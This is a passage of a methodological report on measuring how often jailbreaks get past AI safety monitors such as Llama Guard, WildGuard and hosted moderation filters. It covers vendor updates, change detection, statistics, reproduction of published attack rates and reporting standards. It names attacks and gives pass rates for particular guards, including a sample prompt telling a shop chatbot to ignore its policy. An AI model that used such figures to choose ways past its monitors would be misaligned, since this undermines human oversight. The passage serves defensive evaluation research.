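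Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the same three snapshots and found a much smaller decline. He used 390 questions from Shen and colleagues, with 24 hand-written jailbreaks for each, and counted a question as a success if any of the 24 worked. The rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. New attacks he generated for each snapshot succeeded on more than 80% of questions in all three.

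The any-of-24 rule explains part of the difference, since a few jailbreaks that still work can keep the rate high after most have failed. But Shen and colleagues' best single jailbreak succeeded 99.8% of the time on the March snapshot, well above Takemoto's rate for 24 jailbreaks combined, so the two studies must also have differed in their jailbreaks or success judges. Plain questions also contributed. When Takemoto sent each one 25 times to the November snapshot, 34.4% drew at least one answer that counted as a success. The measured effect of a vendor's update, like the transfer rate, therefore depends on how a study defines success.

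### A drop on one date

Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, success rates on GPT-3.5 fell for every attack except PAIR. The hand-written jailbreaks and most of the attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it largely stopped working.

Chu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the name "GPT-3.5" pointed to the June 2023 snapshot before that date and to a January 2024 snapshot afterwards. This switch is enough to explain the drop, although it doesn't show whether OpenAI had changed the model's training, a filter or both. A tester who had recorded only the model's name might have reported a silent patch.

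The GPT-4 results serve as a control. The name "GPT-4" pointed to one snapshot throughout, and its results stayed fairly stable, with small declines for only two attacks. Both models were tested with the same questions and the same success judge, so a change in the judge is unlikely to have caused the drop on GPT-3.5.

Chu and colleagues suggest that minor updates caused the smaller fluctuations that continued after February. The evidence for this is weak, because hosted models vary from run to run even without updates, and the margins on the main GPT-4 results range from 2 to 11 percentage points.

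### Detecting changes without a new name

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method for detecting unannounced changes directly. It requests a single token from a model, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens, and tests whether those probabilities have shifted. The researchers checked 189 hosted endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

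Some providers were asked about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI both declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed.

Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which shows that a model with public weights is not a fixed test system when another company runs it. To be sure of testing the same guard model throughout, a tester has to download the weights and run them locally. The count doesn't show that open-weight models change more often than closed ones, because it also depends on how many of the 189 endpoints served them.

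At the observed rate, a given endpoint has about a 2% chance of changing during a two-week test. If a study uses separate endpoints for the target model, the monitor and the success judge, the chance that at least one changes is about 7%. These are averages, and some endpoints changed more than once.

Many vendors don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that works without them, using inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two outputs. A tiny change in the model can greatly alter how often each output appears, so a tester can detect the change by repeating those inputs and comparing the results.

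Either method could miss a change to a safety filter, because a filter that acts only on harmful text would not affect responses to harmless probes. To detect changes to the monitor, a tester must also repeat some prompts that the monitor might block.

### What vendors promise

OpenAI's moderation service can act as a monitor or, as in Wan and colleagues' comparison, as a success judge. Its name in OpenAI's current guide is "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI plans to upgrade the model behind that name continuously. The company warns that customers who set their own score thresholds may have to recalibrate them, so a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate in one study may give a different rate in the next. OpenAI has also published a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which is the better choice for a study if it is still available.

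OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available language models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The policy sets no notice period for changes to the filters around a model that stays in service.

Dated snapshots also expire. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI is due to shut down its remaining snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to score their guardrail tests, and Yagubyan measured how often the two smaller models reversed their own verdicts. Other researchers will then generally be unable to repeat those measurements with the same models, but they can still check the scoring if the original researchers have published the responses.

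### How quickly a monitor can change

A monitor can change while the product name stays the same, as happened recently with Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended the model on 12 June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on it, and restored access on 1 July. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers about a jailbreak. According to SecurityBrief, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but was also more likely to block ordinary coding requests.

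This change was announced, but two studies of "Fable 5", one from early June and one from July, still tested different monitors. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't predict how the classifier performs against other jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that a US government centre had tested both the old and new safeguards, a comparison that an outside researcher who began in July couldn't make.

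Some safety researchers want much faster updates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The developer collects jailbreaks detected by its output classifiers, posted online or submitted by testers for a reward. It adds them to the training data and updates both the chat model and the classifiers every 24 hours.

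No real developer has to meet that schedule, but it shows what testers should be prepared for. A two-week study of such a system would cover about 14 versions. The tests would also help change the system, because any jailbreak its classifiers detected would go into the next day's training data.

Clymer and colleagues allow for this in their test design. While hired testers attack the system, the developer updates it after every three requests they fulfil or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, so the tests don't understate the effect of patching. The developer measures account bans separately so that they don't interrupt the main experiment. Testers keep their accounts, but each time they would have been banned, the developer adds to the recorded time they needed.

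### Who can test what

Outside researchers rarely get such an arrangement. *Cybersecurity checks* warns that OpenAI may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access to some models if its traffic looks suspicious. Vendors' terms of service can also bar adversarial testing, so researchers without permission risk losing their accounts even if their purpose is defensive.

These limits affect which systems researchers study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models because vendors often update or withdraw them without notice, and because harmful queries frequently led to account suspensions. Most of the monitors in the studies covered here are open-weight models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, which researchers can download and attack as often as they like. Much less is known about the proprietary filters on the most widely used chatbots. Published transfer rates might make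 those filters seem weaker than they are, since vendors can patch them, but might also make them seem stronger.

Account suspensions can distort results even when a study goes ahead. Suppose a tester plans to send 100 prompts from each of two attacks, using separate accounts, and the vendor suspends an account after 50 blocked prompts. Half of the prompts from attack A pass the monitor, so the tester sends all 100. Only 10% from attack B pass, so the vendor suspends that account after about 56. The pooled pass rate is about 36% for the prompts sent, but would have been 30% for the full set. If the tester instead counts the unsent prompts as blocked, the rate is about 28%.

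Vendors may approve some security researchers for accounts with fewer restrictions. These researchers can finish their tests, but their results may not apply to the filters that ordinary users face.

### A procedure for hosted systems

Testers can't stop a vendor from changing its product, but they can make a change easier to detect and keep it from biasing a comparison:

1. Request dated snapshots wherever they exist. For open-weight guards, download the weights and record the exact revision.
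2. Save the date, time, account type and product for every request, as well as the model that answered, any refusal category and any error message. Turn off automatic fallback to other models.
3. Mix the conditions. If a study compares two attacks, send their prompts in random order over the same period.
4. Run a fixed control set at the start and end of the study, and at least once in between if it lasts more than a few days.
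5. Run the control set twice on the first day to see how many verdicts change when the system presumably hasn't.
6. At the end, have the success judge score the saved responses from the first day again. Their text hasn't changed, so any clear shift in the scores comes from the judge.

Mixing prompts from different attacks matters because testers can otherwise mistake a patch for a difference between the attacks. Suppose a monitor passes 40% of the prompts from each of two attacks, A and B, before the vendor patches it, and 20% afterwards. A tester who runs all of A before the patch and all of B after it will report 40% and 20%, and conclude that A is twice as effective. If the tester mixes the prompts and the patch comes halfway through, both attacks score about 30%.

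A control set should include jailbreaks that the monitor first let through and others that it blocked. It should also contain plain harmful requests, ordinary harmless questions and harmless questions inside jailbreaks, such as the sums that Shen and colleagues used. The tester can hold back some jailbreaks until the end. If only the jailbreaks sent earlier have stopped working, the vendor may have learned from the test.

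### A fall from 30 passes to 18

Suppose 30 of 100 jailbreaks pass a hosted monitor at the start of a study and 18 of 100 pass at the end. The drop is good evidence that the monitor changed only if the tester used the same prompts both times.

If the tester used two different random samples of 100 prompts, a gap of at least 12 would arise by chance about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test) even if the monitor had not changed. The second sample may have contained more prompts that are easy to block.

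If the tester sent the same 100 prompts both times, differences in difficulty cancel out, and only the prompts whose verdict changed provide evidence. Let b be the number that passed at first and were later blocked, and c the number that went the other way. Here b − c must be 12. If the monitor hasn't changed, a reversal in either direction is equally likely. With n = b + c, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

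p = 2 × Σ C(n, k) / 2^n, summed over k from 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The same fall from 30 to 18 can give very different results:

| Passed, then blocked (b) | Blocked, then passed (c) | Probability if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 15 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 24 | 12 | 6.5% |

Pairing, or testing the same prompts each time, helps most when the monitor usually gives the same verdict on the same text. With 24 verdicts changing one way and 12 the other, the monitor is so inconsistent that reusing prompts is hardly better than drawing new ones. Even one changed verdict shows that something is different if the monitor never varies on identical input.

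The repeat run on the first day shows how much the verdicts vary when the system hasn't changed. If about 6 of the 100 verdicts differ between the two first-day runs, as might happen with an LLM judge, and 18 have changed by the end of the study, the increase suggests that the system has changed.

The tester must rerun all 100 prompts, not just the 30 that passed. Suppose every prompt has an independent 30% chance of passing on each run. Only about 9 of the 30 that passed at first would pass again, which would look like a major patch even though the monitor hadn't changed.

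Frequent checks can also cause false alarms. If a tester compares the control set's results on each of 14 later days with those from the first day, and treats any result with a probability below 5% as a change, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as about 50%. Running the set again the same day is an easy way to check a suspicious result.

Even a clear fall doesn't prove that the vendor patched the monitor. The other controls can help to narrow down the cause:

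| Result at the end of the study | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The success judge scores the saved responses differently | The judge changed |
| Answers to ordinary harmless questions also changed | The vendor changed the model, its system prompt or the way it runs the model |
| Harmless questions now fail only inside jailbreaks | A filter or new training targets jailbreak text |
| Another account of the same type still gets the original results | The vendor is applying extra checks to the tester's account |

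More than one of these can happen at once, and outsiders usually can't tell a new filter from new training. Unless the vendor confirms a patch, a tester should report the drop, the dates on either side of it and the results of the controls, and describe the patch as an inference.

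## Comparing and reproducing published transfer rates

A reader who finds two conflicting transfer rates usually has only the two papers to work from. With these, the reader can often tell whether the difference is evidence about the monitors, but can rarely convert the rates to a common basis.

### Reading two figures side by side

For each figure, write down:

- the success definition (passing the monitor, or also drawing a harmful answer)
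- the denominator
- the prompts, including whether each one contains a harmful request
- the monitor's release, template, threshold and position
- the number of attempts per goal
- the success judge, if the rate needed one
- the date of the test, which may be long before the date of the paper

An entry that a paper leaves blank counts as a possible difference. The gap then falls into one of three classes:

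1. It can be interpreted if the two lists differ in one entry and the gap is larger than sampling error. The differing entry is then the likely cause.
2. It can be corrected if the lists differ in more entries but the papers give enough data to convert one figure into the terms of the other.
3. Otherwise it can be neither interpreted nor corrected, and the two figures should not appear in the same ranking.

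In Wang and colleagues' guardrail survey, the pass rate for the same 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet was 56.3% with Llama Guard and 3.3% with WildGuard. Both guards read only the prompt. Only the monitor differed, so the gap reflects the two guards as the team set them up.

Comparing one monitor's end-to-end rate with another's guard pass rate can sometimes show which monitor is better, but not by how much. An attack can't succeed end to end without passing the monitor, so the end-to-end rate is never higher than the guard pass rate for the same attacks. If one monitor has an end-to-end rate of 30% and another has a pass rate of 20%, the second must also have the lower end-to-end rate, provided the other entries match. If the first instead has a pass rate of 30% and the second an end-to-end rate of 20%, either monitor could be better.

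### Four figures for Llama Guard

Published detection rates for Llama Guard on harmful prompts range from under 5% to over 94%. The table compares four of them. Each is the share of harmful prompts that the guard detected, so none depends on a judge of whether an attack succeeded.

| | Wang and colleagues | Young, older guard | Young, newer guard | Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
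| Release | Llama Guard, based on Llama 2 7B | "LlamaGuard-7B", apparently the same release | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
| Caught | 43.7% | 4.5% | 21.8% | 94.3% |
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 935 | 935 | Number not given |
| Source of prompts | Collected jailbreaks, each with a harmful question | About 75% collected jailbreaks, the rest plain requests and new prompts | The same 935 | Meta's internal English test set |
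| Published | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | 2024 |

Which release of Llama Guard each study used has to be inferred. Wang and colleagues write only "Llama Guard", but they describe a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which matches the first release as *Llama Guard* (2023) describes it. Young calls the older guard a community fine-tune, but the model card in its repository is Meta's own card for the first Llama Guard, and the sample code there loads Meta's copy. The repository therefore seems to hold a re-upload of the model that Wang and colleagues tested. Comparing the weight files would show whether it does.

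Young's results show Llama Guard's third release catching 21.8% of 935 prompts, while the first release caught 4.5% of the same prompts. The two rates are comparable because the prompts and the rules for reading verdicts were the same. About 7% of the first release's replies to harmful prompts were presumably unreadable, but counting all of them as catches would raise its rate only to 12%. Comparing the third release's 21.8% only with the 43.7% reported for the first release would suggest instead that Llama Guard got worse.

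The gap between Wang and colleagues' 43.7% and Young's 4.5% is harder to explain, since both teams appear to have tested the same release of the older guard and both took jailbreaks from the JailbreakHub collection. The guard caught about 42 of Young's 935 harmful prompts. Even if all 42 were among the 401 that Young's error table lists as in-the-wild jailbreaks, the guard would have caught about 10% of those, still more than 30 points below Wang and colleagues' figure.

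The most likely cause is a difference in what the prompts contained. Wang and colleagues used a version of the collection that pairs each jailbreak with a forbidden question, while Young used the collected jailbreaks themselves. Most of the general-purpose jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found in this collection had no harmful request in them, so a content guard like Llama Guard can defensibly label them safe. WildGuard caught 78.0% of Young's harmful prompts, which shows that a guard can flag most of them, but it may have been reacting to the jailbreak text rather than to a harmful request. Template differences may also have contributed, and the two papers' totals aren't enough to separate the causes.

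### The developer's score and the outside score

The 94.3% and 21.8% figures differ by 72.5 points, although both are for the same model release and size. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because it is under three points for Young's figure. Rounding the model's weights to save memory doesn't explain it either, because Meta measured a detection rate of 93.9% for a version rounded to eight bits.

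Differences between the prompts could explain the whole gap. In Suleymanov and colleagues' comparison of eight datasets, Llama Guard 3 caught between 26% and 98% of harmful items, depending on the dataset. Meta's test set follows the list of hazards the guard was trained on, and Meta cautions that a guard should do better on data that matches its own policy. Young's set matches that policy much less closely. One prompt labelled harmful asks a shop's chatbot to ignore the return policy and refund an eight-month-old purchase, a request that doesn't clearly belong in any of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories.

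Young's totals also put bounds on the guard's detection rate for the collected jailbreaks. The guard caught about 204 harmful prompts, 26 to 36 of which were new. At most 100 of the remaining 168 to 178 can be JailbreakBench's plain requests, so the guard caught between 68 and 178 of the 700 collected jailbreaks, or about 10% to 25%. The low overall detection rate therefore mostly reflects those 700 prompts.

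The published information doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from differences in the threshold, the template or the handling of unreadable replies. Meta doesn't state the threshold it used for the 94.3%, Young left this guard out of the template test, and Young's paper doesn't report unreadable replies separately. To find out how much the missing requests matter, a tester could insert a harmful question into each of the 700 jailbreaks and rerun the guard with Meta's template.

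Meta's scores for the first Llama Guard are even less usable because the model card doesn't name the metric. It lists 0.945 on Meta's own prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, but readers can't treat either number as the share of prompts caught.

Newer releases have the same problem. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which describes a competing defence, reported detection rates for Llama Guard 4 from 49% to 100%, depending on the attack. A study that used only one of those attacks could have reported either figure.

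### Thirty attacks rebuilt

If published rates disagree because of how teams run their tests, repeating a test under its original settings should give roughly the original result. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried this for 30 jailbreak attacks on chat models, using a system of three language-model agents. The first turns a paper into a detailed plan, the second writes the code, and the third checks the code against the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. The agents could also consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

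The team then ran each attack in one setting from its paper, usually the one with the most recent GPT model. They matched the requests, the target model, the attack's parameters and, where possible, the success judge. They used GPT-4o when the original judge was unavailable or impractical, as in three papers that had relied on human judges.

On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That average hides errors in both directions, from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and the mean absolute gap was 5.7 points. Fourteen attacks came out higher than published, 14 lower and two the same. Eighteen were within five points, and six were off by more than ten. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the rates beside them. Recalculating them leaves the average at 0.26 but raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.)

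Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks under one protocol, with AdvBench requests, a GPT-4o judge and ten target models. Success rates under this protocol varied widely by attack and target model. JAIL-CON-CIT had a published success rate of 92.0% and a rate of 90.6% when rebuilt, but under the common protocol its rate was 0% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on Qwen3-14B. On GPT-5.1, success rates for the 30 attacks ranged from 0% to 94%.

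Changing the target model can therefore move a rate far more than a careful rebuild does. This suggests that much of the disagreement between papers comes from differences in protocol (the models, requests and judges each team chose) rather than from irreproducible results. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment didn't start from pairs of conflicting papers and remove their differences one at a time.

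### Limits of the rebuilding experiment

The average difference of 0.26 points overstates how closely the rebuilt attacks matched the published rates, because only low results were rechecked. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, another agent looked for the fault and tried to fix it. Results that were too high got no such check, even one that was 20 points above its paper's rate. The six attacks that were rechecked had averaged 16.2 points below their published rates. Without this step, the overall average difference would have been about −1.8 points and the mean absolute difference about 7.5 points.

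A rebuilt attack can match a published rate and still differ from the original attack. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point excess partly to their version's more reliable retries, which make it stronger than the original.

Reproduced attacks succeeded more often when the team had the original code. The eight attacks rebuilt from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, while the 22 rebuilt with code averaged 2.0 points above. In a separate test, the team rebuilt five attacks both ways. The mean success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one complicated attack, the code added 48.6 points. The average effect is probably smaller than in this test, because the five attacks included those with the largest gains in the main experiment. Still, a paper's description of an attack is evidently not always enough to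 reproduce it.

The experiment's biggest limitation here is that it tested attacks on chat models without a separate monitor. A rebuilt attack could succeed on the target as often as the original but be easier or harder for a guard to recognise, since small changes in wording can change a classifier's output. Nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment on 30 published guard pass rates. Fang and colleagues also left out attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG.

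Beyer and colleagues used GCG to attack Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable versions of the same set-up, changing the chat template, the filter for disallowed tokens or the precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they removed the system message. Papers often omit these details, so two lists can match in all seven entries and still describe different experiments.

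### Sampling error with 50 or 100 prompts

Before looking for a cause, a reader should check that the gap is larger than chance would produce. If a share p of n independent prompts pass the monitor, a good 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The table gives the interval for three observed rates.

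| Observed rate | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–7.1% | 0–3.7% | 0–0.4% |
| 10% | 4.3–21.4% | 5.5–17.4% | 8.3–12.0% |
| 50% | 36.6–63.4% | 40.4–59.6% | 46.9–53.1% |

A monitor that blocks all 50 jailbreaks in a test set could still have a true pass rate of 7%. Test sets of this size are common. Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts.

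The difference between two measured rates is more uncertain than either rate. Wang and colleagues found that Llama Guard let through 39 of 100 GCG prompts and 48 of 100 AutoDAN prompts written for Llama-3-8B. If these are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the nine-point difference runs from about −5 to 23 points, so the data don't show which attack gets through more often. A study needs about 300 prompts for each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 30%.

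Chance may also explain much of the gaps reported in *Jailbreak Foundry*. If an attack's true success rate is 85%, two independent tests with 50 prompts each will differ by 5.7 percentage points on average, the same as the paper's mean absolute gap. Chance probably contributed less than this, because a rebuilt attack tested on the original requests isn't an independent sample, and some tests may have used more than 50 prompts.

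All these intervals assume that the prompts are independent. Ten jailbreaks built around the same harmful request are not, because a guard that recognises the request may catch all ten. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per request and ρ, normally between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results are within a request. With 100 requests, ten jailbreaks for each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 1,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 270 independent ones, and a margin of three points becomes six. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of monitoring systems, widens its intervals in this way for two datasets whose prompts share base prompts.

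### Why totals are seldom enough

Most mismatches between published rates can't be resolved from the percentages alone, because a percentage doesn't show which items it counts. In Wang and colleagues' GCG test on Llama-3-8B, for example, 39% of prompts passed the guard and 13% succeeded without a guard, so the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 0% to 13%. If both results were published for each prompt, readers could count how many prompts passed the guard and also succeeded.

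What a reader needs depends on the mismatch:

| Mismatch | What would repair it |
|---|---|
| Denominator | The counts behind each percentage |
| Success judge | The saved responses, or the judge's error rates on that target model and attack |
| Threshold | The monitor's score for every item, harmful and benign |
| Mix of prompts | The verdict on each prompt, if the two sets overlap or share categories |
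| Number of attempts | The result of every attempt, which gives the rate for fewer attempts but not for more |
| Template, or the text the monitor read | A new run |
| Release of the monitor | A new run, if the release is still available |

Without logs, the main way to correct a published rate is to adjust for the judge's known errors, but few papers publish error rates that apply to another team's responses. Saved responses are much more useful. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, using one rubric with four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled compliance, which is the usual attack success rate, ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. If eight papers had each used a different one of these graders and published only a percentage, readers could not have known that the responses were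 identical.

The three smallest graders caused most of the spread, mainly by labelling harmful answers as evasion. Without them, the highest rate was about twice the lowest. On a second set of 900 responses, one of the three agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time, mostly on clear refusals, but never used the label "compliance". Bin Safi points out that printing the number of responses under each label exposes this fault with no extra work, so readers can be warned even when a paper's responses can't be released.

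Reproducing a rate from logs also requires the labelling rules. Bin Safi made several decisions after the first round of labelling, such as how to count an answer that explains how to prevent the harm in question. These decisions raised one grader's share of non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, while its compliance rate moved only from 21.8% to 22.0%. A reader who had the responses but not these decisions could reproduce the compliance rates but not the shares of non-refusals.

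Most of the repairs in the table need only an identifier for each prompt, its category, the monitor's score, the judge's label and the attempt number, none of which would help an attacker much. Full logs also contain working jailbreaks and harmful answers, which is the argument against publishing them. Young withheld the detailed attack templates for this reason. Researchers can leave this text out of the published logs and share it with other laboratories on request.

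### Standard benchmarks and new prompts

Using the same benchmark removes one difference between studies. Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on the jailbreak benchmarks that Wang and colleagues had used and reported the same two rates, which makes the results easier to compare. The benefit shrinks when teams use different parts of a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues complain that researchers often don't document how they chose their subset, so anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun every earlier method.

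The drawback of public benchmarks is that developers can train on them. Young's results are mixed on whether this has inflated the scores of particular guards, but the risk grows with a benchmark's age and popularity. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixed, separate sets for training and testing, and new held-out prompts at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter.

Results on new prompts can't be compared directly with older results. If one guard lets through 10% of the spring prompts and another lets through 20% of the autumn prompts, the autumn prompts may just be harder to catch. Running the first guard on the autumn prompts solves this, which is easy if its weights are public but impossible if it is a hosted monitor that the vendor has since changed. A sensible compromise is to report results on a standard benchmark for comparison and on a new set as a check, and to give more weight to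 the new set when the results conflict about how good a monitor is.

One jailbreak that gets through proves that a weakness exists, even if the benchmark is contaminated. Training on a benchmark should make a guard better at catching its prompts, so low pass rates on public benchmarks deserve suspicion, but a miss on a public prompt is, if anything, stronger evidence of a weakness than a miss on a new one.

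But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a single example doesn't show how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes, so an operator choosing between two monitors still needs the rates.

### A minimum reporting record

Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures to accompany any jailbreak rate, including the exact grader, the count for each label, the full rubric and how much the grader varies when it repeats a judgement. A study of transfer to a monitor needs a wider record, which can still fit on one page:

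1. **Rate.** The formula, and whether it counts goals, prompts or responses.
2. **Counts.** Attacks sent, working without the monitor, passing it, and doing both, for each attack and category.
3. **Prompts.** The benchmark's version, the identifiers of the items used, the rule for choosing them, the source model, and whether every prompt contains a harmful request.
4. **Monitor.** All the settings listed at the end of the section on setting up the monitor.
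5. **Attempts.** Prompts per goal, responses per prompt and verdicts per exchange, with the temperatures and the stopping rule.
6. **Success judge.** The model, rubric and cutoff, the count for each label, and its error rates on a labelled sample from the same study.
7. **Dates.** The first and last day of testing, the version of every hosted model, and the results of any control prompts.
8. **Uncertainty.** A confidence interval that allows for prompts sharing a request.
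9. **Files.** The code, the results for each item, and a note of what the team withheld and why.

The most important entries fit in the sentence that reports the result. For the invented study at the start of the discussion of denominators, with a made-up false alarm rate added, that sentence could read: "Of 400 jailbreaks that worked on the source model, 120 passed Llama Guard 3 8B (30%, 95% interval 26% to 35%) and 60 also drew a harmful answer (15%), with one attempt each and a 2% false alarm rate on 1,000 ordinary conversations."
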